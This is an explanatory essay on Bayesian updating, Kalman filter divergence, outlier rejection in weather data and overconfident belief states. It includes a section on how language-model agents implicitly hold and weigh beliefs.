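# When strong expectations override evidence in perception and in the belief states of agents

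## How does a system combine what it expects with what it observes?

Perceiving, for an animal or a machine, means estimating what the world is like from sensor signals. Those signals are noisy and leave out most of the world, so perceiving systems generally also use a world model to predict what they are about to observe. Each new estimate is a compromise between the prediction and the observation. This usually works well. It lets a radar keep tracking an aircraft through a few bad echoes, and it lets a reader get past a misprint without noticing it. But a system can also give its prediction so much weight that contrary observations no longer correct its errors.

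*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a large office building. Its motors sometimes leave it where it was or carry it too far. Its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. If the robot acted on its latest reading alone, it would do the same thing in all places that look alike. To do better, it has to keep a running estimate of its position, use its map and last movement to predict what it should see next, and correct the estimate using what it does see.

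The estimate before the observation is the prior, or expectation, and the estimate after it is the posterior. A prior can be based on evidence rather than prejudice. The National Center for Atmospheric Research's *DART Tutorial Part 1* (2023), a course on merging weather models with measurements, lists possible sources of a prior for the outside temperature: measurements of other things, a forecast that started from earlier observations, the laws of physics, and the known range of the climate. Most of this summarizes older evidence, so discarding the prior whenever a reading disagrees with it would also be a mistake.

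### Bayes' rule

The rule for merging the two is more than 250 years old. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence equals its probability before, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ($P(E \mid H)$), divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Statisticians call $P(E \mid H)$ the likelihood.

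The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real figures. A randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying during the year. Suppose you then learn that the person was at least 75 years old. That was true of 57% of those who died and only 5.6% of those who lived, so the evidence is about ten times as probable if the person died. This multiplies the odds of death by about ten and raises the probability to 8.2%. Despite the strong evidence, the person probably survived the year, because the prior probability of death was so low.

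By Bayes' rule, if $P(H)$ is exactly 1, then $P(H \mid E)$ is also 1, whatever the evidence. A prior of 0.999999 can fall, but lowering it to even odds takes evidence about a million times as probable under the alternative as under $H$.

### One quantity with normal errors

The rule becomes simple arithmetic when the system estimates a single number and all errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Let $x$ be the expected value and $P$ its variance, which is the average squared error. Let $y$ be the instrument's reading and $R$ the variance of its error. Precision is one divided by the variance. *Effect of Prior Direction Expectation on the Accuracy and Precision*, a paper on eye movements, illustrates the idea with driving. A driver relies mostly on sight on a clear day, but more on what they already know about the road in rain or darkness, when sight is imprecise.

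Multiplying the two bell curves, as Bayes' rule requires, gives a third bell curve. Its precision is the sum of the two precisions, and its centre is the average of $x$ and $y$, each weighted by its precision. A little rearrangement turns this into the form that engineers use:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K\,(y - x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P$$

The difference $y - x$ between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation, or prediction error in neuroscience. The gain $K$ is the fraction of the innovation that is added to the prediction to get the new estimate. It ranges from 0, where the estimate stays at the prediction, to 1, where the estimate equals the reading.

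Suppose a system expects a temperature of 20 degrees with variance 1, and a thermometer with error variance 4 reads 26. The gain is 1/(1+4) = 0.2 and the innovation is 26 − 20 = 6, so the estimate rises by 1.2 to 21.2, and the variance falls to 0.8. If the system were more confident in its expectation, with a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the same reading would have a gain of about 0.0025 and raise the estimate only to 20.015, which rounds to 20.

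| Variance of the expectation | Reading | Gain | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 26 | 0.2 | 21.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.2 | 28 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 0.0025 | 20.015 | 0.00998 |

Whether the tiny update in the last row is a fault depends on where the variance of 0.01 came from. 400 independent readings of this thermometer would justify that variance, and one more reading should barely change an estimate based on 400. But the update would be just as small if a programmer had typed in 0.01 without anyone taking those readings.

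In the first three rows of the table, the new variance in the last column is 0.8 whether the reading matched the expectation or missed it by 40 degrees, because the formulas for $K$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ don't contain $y$. After the reading of 60, the system estimates 28 with a claimed error of about 0.9 degrees, although 28 is eight standard deviations from the expectation and sixteen from the thermometer reading. Both sources make 28 very unlikely, but the system is as confident in it as if they had agreed. Gustafsson and Hendeby note in *Kalman Filter Properties* that the general version of the rule has the same property. Measurements affect the estimate but not its variance, so an engineer can compute every future variance before the first measurement arrives.

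So this update never detects a conflict between expectation and observation. With these variances, the innovation should rarely exceed 5 degrees in either direction, so an innovation of 40 should be treated as a warning, but catching it requires a separate test. The update misses the conflict because it assumes normal errors with known variances. Under other assumptions, Bayes' rule can leave a system less certain after a surprising reading than it was before.

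### Estimates that move through time

Most quantities of interest change between readings. The standard tool for following them is the Kalman filter, which Kalman published in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). It alternates between two steps, which *The Discrete Kalman Filter* describes as a predictor and a corrector. The correcting step is the update above. The predicting step carries the estimate forward to the next moment:

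$$x_{\text{pred}} = a\,x, \qquad P_{\text{pred}} = a^2 P + Q$$

Here $a$ describes how the quantity changes by itself from one step to the next ($a = 1$ if the model predicts no change). $Q$ is the process noise, the variance of the changes that the model cannot predict. The online tutorial page *Adding process noise* gives the examples of a resistor, whose value drifts a little with room temperature, and an aircraft, which needs a much larger $Q$ because its pilot may turn at any moment.

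$Q$ determines whether the filter keeps responding to new readings. In the thermometer example, with a starting variance of 1 and $Q$ set to zero, each reading makes the estimate more certain and nothing makes it less certain. The gain falls from 1/5 at the first reading to 1/14 at the tenth and 1/104 at the hundredth, and continues toward zero. This is correct if the temperature never changes. If it does change, the filter follows it more and more slowly while its reported uncertainty keeps falling, which can lead to what engineers call filter divergence. With $Q$ set to 0.1, the gain settles near 0.15 because each prediction adds back the uncertainty that each reading removes. The estimate then keeps fluctuating with the thermometer's noise.

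The full filter uses matrices instead of single numbers to handle many quantities together. It can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as an aircraft's speed from a series of positions. For a linear system with normally distributed noise, it gives the exact Bayesian answer, but only if the real system matches the model, including the chosen values of $Q$ and $R$.

People seem to weigh expectation against evidence in much the same way. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, showed participants two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, had them reproduce each colour from memory, and then asked them to predict the next pair. On average, the predictions missed by 39.2 degrees of the colour wheel and the reproductions by 19.9. When the colours were random, so that expectations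 could not help, reproductions were worse by 1.6 to 3.8 degrees. Those averages imply a weight of very roughly a quarter on the expectation. The researchers also compared participants' errors with those of an ideal precision-weighted average and found no detectable difference. This result is an average over many trials, and the expectations were mostly good. In one version of the task, the typical colour occasionally jumped to a new value, and an expectation formed before a jump pulls perception toward a colour that is no longer relevant.

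### Agents that cannot see the whole state

A thermometer measures the quantity being estimated, but the robot in the office building works in a partially observable environment, where its observations do not reveal the full state of the world. A single bell curve is also inadequate for its estimate because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the robot might be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and the average of those is a place where it almost certainly is not. They instead use a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world could be in. A properly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that bears on where it is now, so the agent can discard the history.

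Their smallest example has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The agent can tell when it is on the goal, but the other three squares look identical. A move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. If a wall blocks the way, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of one third. It then moves east, and the predicting step uses the map to update the probabilities of the four squares: 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. When the agent observes no goal, it sets the third probability to zero and scales up the rest, which gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east again and observes no goal, the probability of the last square is 0.736. Unlike in the thermometer case, the agent's certainty here depends on what it observes, since seeing the goal would have put all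 the probability on the third square at once.

### Where a language model keeps its beliefs

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a text, writes an action such as a search or a command, and receives the result as more text. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe such agents in the same formal terms as the robot, with a belief state that changes on every pass through the loop. In practice, the agent usually doesn't store a belief state. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write that a typical agent maps its history to an action and has no explicit belief over the hidden state. *PABU* (2026) likewise describes the standard design as conditioning on the whole history as a growing prompt. Two histories that ought to produce the same belief can therefore lead to different actions because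 their wording differs.

The agent's beliefs are implicit in both its trained weights and the text in its context, and the balance between them shifts as the text grows. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how strongly a crude built-in expectation, the overall frequency of each word, influences the next-word predictions of Llama models. Across 200 coherent passages, this influence fell quickly as text accumulated and then levelled off. How much the context explained, rather than its length, drove the fall. This behaves somewhat like a gain, although nobody explicitly programmed one into the models.

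Implicit beliefs can be quite accurate. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed six open models long strings of letters from 40 random processes with hidden states. They chose processes that the models had learned to predict well, computed the correct belief state at each point, and fitted a simple linear formula (a probe) to estimate it from the models' internal activations. At the best layer, the probes accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation. But an agent may not act on a belief that a probe can find. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) described three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving through a small maze, chose a direction even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked.

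A Kalman filter carries an estimate and its variance, and the variance determines how far the next reading will move the estimate. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to test whether language models carry anything like the variance. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 0.5, but one more head should move the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. The researchers gave nine open-weight models evidence about a coin, either as a written-out record of tosses or as a summary of the counts. They then added the same sixteen new tosses to each and used the size of the shift to calculate how many tosses the old belief had counted as. For a Bayesian observer, 64 tosses count as 64 in either form. For the models, they counted as between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The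 largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

The researchers propose that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and re-estimate its weight from the text each time. Results from three of the models support this. When they reasoned before answering and wrote the counts out, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in both forms. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came out near 64 in both forms, so the defect is not universal, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Still, few of the beliefs an agent forms about a website or a codebase come with a count it can write down, as coin tosses do.

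A Kalman filter represents its confidence in its expectation as an explicit variance, so the effect of overconfidence can be calculated exactly. An object tracker also uses its expectation to decide which of several observations belongs to the object it is following. The theory of predictive processing describes human brains as constantly making a similar comparison between expectation and observation, but experimenters can only infer people's expectations from reports, behaviour and brain signals. Neural networks, and the agents that run on them, draw their expectations from training and from text, and generally attach no variance that an observer could check.

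## When is it right to disregard an observation?

When a weather reading is far from anything expected, the instrument or the person recording it is usually at fault. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes 19 automatic checks that flag 0.24% of more than 1.5 billion daily weather values as errors. The team examined samples of the flagged values by hand, using scans of the observers' original forms where available, and judged only 1% to 2% to be genuine. Most of these flags mark contradictions within a station's own record, such as a daily maximum below the minimum. Among values flagged only because they were extreme for that place and season, 10% to 12% were genuine. Discarding such values is therefore right about nine times in ten, but the remaining cases include the real extremes that climate researchers most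 want to study.

Weather forecasters face the same choice, with a forecast as the expectation. According to *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used to reject most surface pressure readings that differed from its short-range forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals (hPa). This was usually reasonable, since the forecast and the instrument each have a typical error of about 0.5 hPa. Near the centre of a deep cyclone, however, the forecast itself can be wrong by more than 4 hPa. ECMWF slides show this for the storm that hit France on 27 December 1999. The model predicted a pressure of 970 hPa, but the observed pressure was 963.5 hPa. The system rejected some of the observations even though neighbouring stations supported them.

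In *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, Tavolato and Isaksen (2010) also studied 18 months of differences between readings and forecasts. Large differences were much more common than a normal distribution allows, but for most instruments they didn't look like errors unrelated to the weather. ECMWF now keeps many of these outlying readings but gives them less weight. Tavolato and Isaksen report that ECMWF typically relaxed its rejection limit from about 5 to 15 standard deviations.

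### Telepathy and the probability of deceit

The best-known argument for disbelieving striking data is in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. In an experiment published in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Over 37,100 trials, the expected number of correct guesses by chance is 7420, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9410, which is 25.8 standard deviations too many. The data are about $10^{136}$ times as probable if she could really guess at that rate as if she was guessing at random.

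If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, almost any prior would now give way to telepathy. But a recording error, a hidden mirror, selective reporting or outright fraud could have produced the same report. Jaynes groups all of these under "deception". Let $T$ stand for telepathy, $C$ for chance, $E$ for error or deceit, and $D$ for the reported data. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(D \mid T)\,P(T) + P(D \mid C)\,P(C) + P(D \mid E)\,P(E)}$$

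The data make the chance term negligible. If error or deceit would produce the report about as easily as telepathy would, the likelihoods cancel and only the priors of $T$ and $E$ matter. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at one in ten billion. If the prior for error or deceit is one in a thousand, the report makes both about a thousand times more probable. Telepathy rises to about one in ten million and error or deceit to near certainty, so error or deceit is still ten million times as probable as telepathy. A higher score would not change this ratio, because it would only be further evidence against chance.

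This reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, and changed their minds only after the fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. He had a similar experience when he and G. L. Bretthorst reported a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Colleagues at first found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst won people over by giving away their programs so that doubters could test the method on their own data. The results were persuasive because they would have been improbable if the claim were false.

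### Which source has the heavier tails

In Jaynes's example, the alternatives are separate hypotheses. The same competition arises when a system estimates a single number. The outcome then depends on how much probability the two distributions give to values far from the centre, in their tails. A. P. Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 derived the first mathematical results on this problem, which statisticians call conflict resolution.

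Thomas Lumley's *Bayesian surprise* (2017) sets out the two simplest cases. Suppose a system expects a value near 0 and receives one reading. If both the prior and the reading's error are normal with variance 1, the estimate is halfway between the expected value and the reading. If one of the two instead has a Student t distribution with one degree of freedom (the Cauchy distribution), it has a similar peak but much heavier tails. At a distance of 10 from the centre, the normal density is about $10^{-22}$ and the Student density is about 0.003. If the reading is 10, at least one of the two sources must be far off, and it is vastly more likely to be the one with the Student distribution.

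The table shows the most probable value after a single reading.

| Reading | Both normal | Error has heavy tails | Prior has heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.42 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 9.80 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.02 | 99.98 |

When only the error has heavy tails, a reading of 2 moves the estimate further than a reading of 100 does, because the more extreme a reading is, the more the system treats it as a fault. When only the prior has heavy tails, the system abandons its expectation instead. If both have heavy tails, a reading of 10 produces a posterior with two equally high peaks, one near the expected value of 0 and one near 10. The system is then less certain than before the reading, which is sensible when two sources conflict and neither is known to be more reliable.

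Bayes' rule can justify ignoring the observation, ignoring the prior or compromising between them, depending on the tails assumed for their distributions. People rarely have good grounds for that assumption. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, note that prior information may reveal a lot about a distribution's centre and spread but reveals very little about its tails. They favour heavy-tailed priors, which lose influence when the data contradict them, and suggest that the usual light-tailed ones could be called "dogmatic". The theory also covers only fairly simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, write that existing results do not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use.

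### A fault or a real change

Heavy-tailed errors protect an estimate from a broken sensor, but they also make it slow to follow a real change. Suppose the quantity in the example really is 10 and every reading is exactly 10. With a normal prior and normal errors, the estimate is 5 after one reading and 9.1 after ten. With heavy-tailed errors, the most probable value is only 2.7 after ten readings. It jumps to 9.5 at the twelfth, when twelve independent large errors become less probable than a badly wrong prior.

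Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, shows why no filter can avoid this trade-off. A filter should ignore a sensor fault that affects one reading, but follow a jump in the quantity itself as fast as possible, because the jump affects all later readings. Right after the first suspicious reading, the two look the same. Ruckdeschel gives a filter for each case. The first limits the size of any correction to the estimate. The second, which he suggests calling the "hysteric filter", limits the share of the innovation that can be attributed to measurement error, so that it follows large jumps closely. He then runs both together, using the first filter's estimates until there is a run of large innovations and then retroactively substituting the second filter's. A run of five worked well in his examples, so handling both cases meant a delay of about five steps.

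Waiting for a surprising reading to repeat works only if faults don't repeat. A stuck or badly calibrated sensor can also give a run of surprising readings, and these are not independent evidence. Durre and colleagues treat 20 or more identical daily temperatures in a row as an error. A second instrument, like the neighbouring stations in the French storm, is more informative than further readings from the first. Trackers often decide whether to keep an observation with a fixed rule, the validation gate, which discards any observation too far from the predicted one.

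Engineers are still working on the problem. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) proposes a filter that handles both outlying measurements and abrupt changes in the state with little computation. According to the paper, earlier robust filters either could not handle such changes or had to recompute their full uncertainty at each step.

### Where Bayesian updating itself fails

In all of these cases, the truth was among the possibilities the system considered. If the truth is not among them, a system can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident in a false belief.

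The simplest case is a prior of exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change. Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion is different, because Mrs Stewart's score would have overwhelmed it if he could have ruled out error and deceit. In practice, a prior is usually zero because someone left the possibility out of the model, not because they judged it impossible. A robot whose map lacks a newly built corridor gives zero probability to being there, so it will interpret whatever its sensors detect in the corridor as a view of somewhere else. Zeros are less permanent when the world changes, because the prediction step can restore probability to a state, but only if the model allows a way to reach it.

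A subtler failure occurs when every available model is wrong. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior still narrows to a limited set of candidates as data accumulate. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, for a much wider class of models, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the data's probability under the true process to its probability under the model.

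For example, suppose a system observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, a 30% chance of heads and a 60% chance. Both are false, but 60% is closer, and the average toss multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by about 1.07. After 100 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the odds are about 800 to 1, and after 1000 they are about $10^{29}$ to 1. More data therefore make the system practically certain of a falsehood. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so these odds don't show that both fit badly.

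Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle. If the candidates are 40% and 60%, they are equally far from the truth, and the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus is about 100 either way, which gives odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1 in favor of one candidate. Later the surplus may reverse, and the system will become just as certain of the other. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study learning under Berk's conditions and identify a way that departing from Bayes' rule may benefit an agent when none of its candidate models is exactly right.

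### Hypotheses that explain everything

A belief can also survive because its holder stretches it to fit each new observation. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

Suppose someone in an office hears a fire alarm and knows from experience that 95% of alarms there are drills. The bell sounds the same in a drill and in a fire, so its sound doesn't help them tell which this is. But if one drill in a hundred uses a smoke machine and half of all real fires produce visible smoke on that floor, then seeing smoke lowers the probability of a drill from 95% to about 28%. The person might instead think "they must be using a smoke machine" and remain 95% sure it's a drill. They have then replaced the hypothesis "this is a drill"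 with "this is a drill with smoke" but kept the original prior, even though drills with smoke are a hundred times rarer than drills. If they do this with every observation, the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and nothing they see can change their mind.

Jaynes's deception hypothesis could become unfalsifiable in the same way. Doubters who had run Bretthorst's programs on their own data could then have suspected the programs, and after that their computers. Each suspicion needs its own prior, and a chain of several is much less probable than the first alone.

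### Comparing confidence with error

To check whether a system is working properly, it is therefore better to compare its reported uncertainty with its actual error, and to look for cases where the uncertainty is smaller than the error. How far an observation moves the estimate doesn't show whether the system is working properly.

If the stations were right about the French storm, the model was off by 6.5 hPa, about thirteen times the typical forecast error of 0.5 hPa. The system that considers only 30% and 60% for a fair coin ends up reporting almost no uncertainty, though it is wrong by ten percentage points. By contrast, a system that divides its probability evenly between 0 and 10 after a contradictory reading may be wrong, but it reports high uncertainty about which value is right. The criterion also rules out the opposite error, in which a filter follows every faulty reading while reporting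 high accuracy.

One large error is not enough to show a failure. If errors are normally distributed, about one in twenty will exceed twice the claimed standard deviation even when that standard deviation is correct. Over many cases, the squared error should on average equal the claimed variance. For a belief state, about 99 in 100 of the statements assigned 99% probability should be true. The real error is seldom known while a system is running, so engineers also use statistical tests to check whether the innovations (the differences between observations and predictions) are about as large as the claimed uncertainty implies.

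## Why does a Kalman filter stop responding to its measurements?

A Kalman filter's model determines the variance and gain at every step before any reading arrives. The variance reflects the size of the actual errors only if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the errors can stay large while the gain falls, so the readings that could correct them have less and less effect.

*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a survey of methods for merging models with observations, describes the result as an estimate that departs dramatically from the true signal and that the filter can no longer correct. This divergence often happens because the filter underestimates the error at step after step. How large an error counts as divergence is partly a matter of convention. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) counts a robust filter as diverged if, after settling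 down, its squared error ever exceeds the largest that an ordinary Kalman filter produced in any trial under the same conditions.

The mechanism is easiest to see by writing the real error next to the claimed variance. Let $e$ be the true value minus the estimate, $d$ the change in the true value that the model failed to predict, and $v$ the error of the next reading. For a model that predicts no change,

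$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-K)(e + d) - K v, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)(P + Q)$$

Each reading removes a fifth of the existing error $e$ when the gain is 0.2, but only a thousandth when the gain is 0.001. At the lower gain, almost all the error caused by each unpredicted change $d$ stays in the estimate. The formula for the claimed variance includes neither $e$ nor $d$.

### A filter that has averaged 100 readings

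Suppose a filter estimates a level that its model treats as constant ($Q = 0$), from readings with error variance 1, and starts with no prior information about the level. Its estimate is then the average of all readings so far, and its gain at the $n$th reading is $1/n$. After 100 readings, the standard deviation it computes for its estimate is 0.1.

Now the level jumps by 10. The next reading misses the prediction by about 10, but the gain is 1/101, so the estimate moves by only 0.1. The filter needs 100 readings after the jump to close half the gap, because the average then contains as many new readings as old ones. At that point the filter calculates a standard deviation of 0.07 for its estimate, although the estimate is still off by 5.

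With $Q = 0.01$, the gain settles at about 0.095 instead of falling toward zero, and half the gap closes in about 7 readings. The table compares the two filters, leaving out the noise in the readings.

| Readings since the jump | Error, $Q = 0$ | Claimed standard deviation, $Q = 0$ | Error, $Q = 0.01$ | Claimed standard deviation, $Q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 0.100 | 9.05 | 0.31 |
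| 7 | 9.35 | 0.097 | 4.97 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 7.81 | 0.088 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.071 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Both filters are badly overconfident just after the jump. The filter with $Q = 0.01$ takes 28 readings to bring its error back within two of its computed standard deviations. The averaging filter takes about 250,000 readings, because its computed standard deviation keeps shrinking along with its error.

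If the level had never jumped, the averaging filter would have been more accurate. After 100 readings, its typical error would be 0.1 and still falling, while the other filter's would stay near 0.22 because its estimate keeps following the noise. An engineer who sets $Q$ is therefore guessing how often the world changes. From the first reading after the jump, the averaging filter produces a run of innovations near 10 when they should be about 1, but as with the thermometer, only a separate test would detect this.

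### Early work on divergence

Aerospace engineers ran into this problem soon after Kalman published his filter, and Schlee, Standish and Toda wrote about it in 1967. In *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, Price (1968) derived a formula for the real error variance when the model has the wrong dynamics or noise levels, and gave conditions under which that variance stays bounded. Roughly, old errors must die away by themselves, and the new errors added at each step must be limited in size. In the equation for $e$ above, both conditions hold if $K$ stays above some positive value and $d$ stays bounded.

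Navigators at the time had good reason to worry about wrong noise levels. In *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory report, Nishimura (1970) mentions solar pressure, meteoroid impacts and fuel leaks as disturbances during a flight of about 200 days to Mars, and nobody could put exact variances on these. He therefore compared three variances: the one the filter computes, the actual variance of its estimates, and the one a filter with correct assumptions would achieve. He proved that the computed variance never falls below the actual one if the engineer's figures for the initial variance, process noise and measurement noise are all at least as large as the true figures. If they are all too small, the computed variance never exceeds the actual one.

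This is the argument for overstating noise when in doubt, and the example above fits it. For a level that never changes, $Q = 0.01$ is too large, and the claimed 0.31 is safely above the real 0.22. But overstating can also make estimates worse. In Nishimura's simulation of a ground station tracking a spacecraft by its distance, the position error overshot significantly when the filter assumed either half or ten times the true initial variance of the speed.

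Nishimura's guarantee also requires the equations of motion and measurement to be correct. Fitzgerald's *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (1971) showed that the mean squared error can grow without limit, and that assuming more process noise may or may not correct this. It demonstrated both "apparent" and "true" divergence in a simple one-variable system. Engineers generally use "apparent divergence" to mean that the real error stays bounded but is larger than the error the filter calculates, and "true divergence" to mean that the real error has no bound.

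The filters in the table can show both kinds of divergence. Suppose the level drifts upward by 0.1 per step instead of jumping, and both filters start when the drift does. After 1000 readings, the averaging filter is 50 behind, with a claimed standard deviation of 0.03. Its error will keep growing, so this is true divergence. The filter with $Q = 0.01$ settles about 0.95 behind, with a claimed standard deviation of 0.31. Process noise has limited its error, so this is apparent divergence. But if the drift starts at zero and speeds up by 0.001 per step, this filter's error also grows without limit, reaching about 9.4 by the thousandth reading. A larger $Q$ would reduce the error, but no fixed $Q$ would keep it bounded.

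### Motion and bias that the model leaves out

Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, called divergence "perhaps the greatest detriment" to the Kalman filter and worked through an example. One spacecraft approaches another, which is in a circular orbit a few kilometres away, and measures the closing speed by Doppler radar. The filter models the closing speed as constant. Hagar's equations show that this is true, to a first approximation, only if the line between the two craft is exactly horizontal as seen from the target. At any other fixed angle, the difference in gravity between the two positions changes the closing speed, slowly at first and then faster.

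With no process noise, the gain after $m$ readings is $P_0/(mP_0 + R)$, where $P_0$ is the variance at the start. It tends to zero, so the estimate freezes while the true speed departs from it. With process noise the gain settles at a value that depends only on the ratio $f = Q/R$:

$$K_\infty = \frac{f + \sqrt{f^2 + 4f}}{2 + f + \sqrt{f^2 + 4f}}$$

For $f$ = 0.01, this gives the 0.095 of the earlier example. The readings then keep correcting the estimate, but Hagar concludes that process noise only delays divergence here, because the error in the model grows without limit. The delay may be enough for the navigator, since a rendezvous lasts a limited time.

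In *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a US Navy report for safety engineers, Cantone and Chirkis (2019) tested a filter that models a vehicle as parked while it actually moves about two feet in 20 seconds. They tried four values of the process noise variance $Q$. With $Q = 0.001$ the estimate is smooth but, in their words, "bears no resemblance to the truth". If the readings have an error variance of 0.1 square feet, as in the report's preceding experiment, the estimate ends up about 0.7 feet behind the vehicle, while the filter calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 feet. Under the same assumption, the steady gain would rise from 0.10 at $Q = 0.001$ to 0.92 at $Q = 1$. With $Q = 1$ the estimate follows the noisy readings almost exactly, and Cantone and Chirkis ask why anyone would have a filter at all.

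Their experiment shows why $Q$ is a poor substitute for modeling the missing motion. A filter whose model included a speed could follow this vehicle closely and still smooth the noise. But an engineer has to know what is missing from the model to add it. Cantone and Chirkis give the example of a satellite filter that doesn't account for the extra drag when the atmosphere expands. When a filter runs smoothly but diverges from the real solution, they list the possible causes as a missing force or bias, poor initial alignment, or faulty processing of the accelerometer and gyroscope signals.

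A constant sensor bias is even harder to correct. If every reading is 1 too high, the averaging filter converges on a value that is 1 too high while its computed uncertainty falls toward zero. Adding process noise doesn't help, because it only gives more weight to readings with the same bias. The innovations also look normal, since the filter predicts the biased readings correctly. Only a second source of information or a model that includes the bias can reveal the error.

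### Certainty about a heading that the data cannot reveal

The standard filter requires a straight-line relationship between what it estimates and what it measures, which most real sensors don't provide. A radar or laser scanner, for instance, measures distance and direction, which depend on map coordinates through square roots and angles. The extended Kalman filter replaces this curved relationship with its tangent at the current estimate, a step called linearization. The variance it computes is then correct for the tangent, which may be the wrong line.

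The best-studied failure of this kind occurs in simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map of an unknown place while using that map to locate itself. From the late 1980s, researchers generally assumed that a Kalman filter was theoretically sound for this task if it tracked the robot, all its landmarks and the correlations between them. *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) proved this assumption wrong for a stationary robot.

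The robot measures the distance and direction of a beacon relative to itself. Turning the robot and all its surroundings together would not change any measurement, so no number of measurements can reveal which way the robot faces on the map, and its uncertainty about this should never change. Julier and Uhlmann showed that the filter leaves its heading estimate unchanged only if the slopes of its tangents satisfy an exact condition. The filter computes those slopes from noisy readings and imperfect estimates, so they generally violate the condition.

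A simplified calculation shows where the false information comes from. Let $h$ be the error in the robot's heading and $s$ the sideways error in the beacon's position, at a distance $r$. Together they change the predicted direction of the beacon by $s/r - h$. If the filter always used the same $r$, all its readings would measure this one combination, and it could not separate $h$ from $s$. But the filter recalculates $r$ from its latest estimate. If it uses 100 metres for one reading and 101 for the next, it has two different equations and can solve them for both $h$ and $s$. The filter treats the difference between the equations as evidence about the heading, although that difference comes entirely from its own changing estimate.

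In Julier and Uhlmann's simulation, the robot starts with a heading uncertainty of 5 degrees and observes one beacon about 120 metres away. By the end of the run, the filter's heading variance has fallen below 6% of its initial value, a standard deviation of about 1.2 degrees or less, although the true uncertainty hasn't decreased at all. Increasing the sensor noise assumed by the filter doesn't solve the problem, because the fault is in how the equations relate to one another and doesn't depend on the size of the noise.

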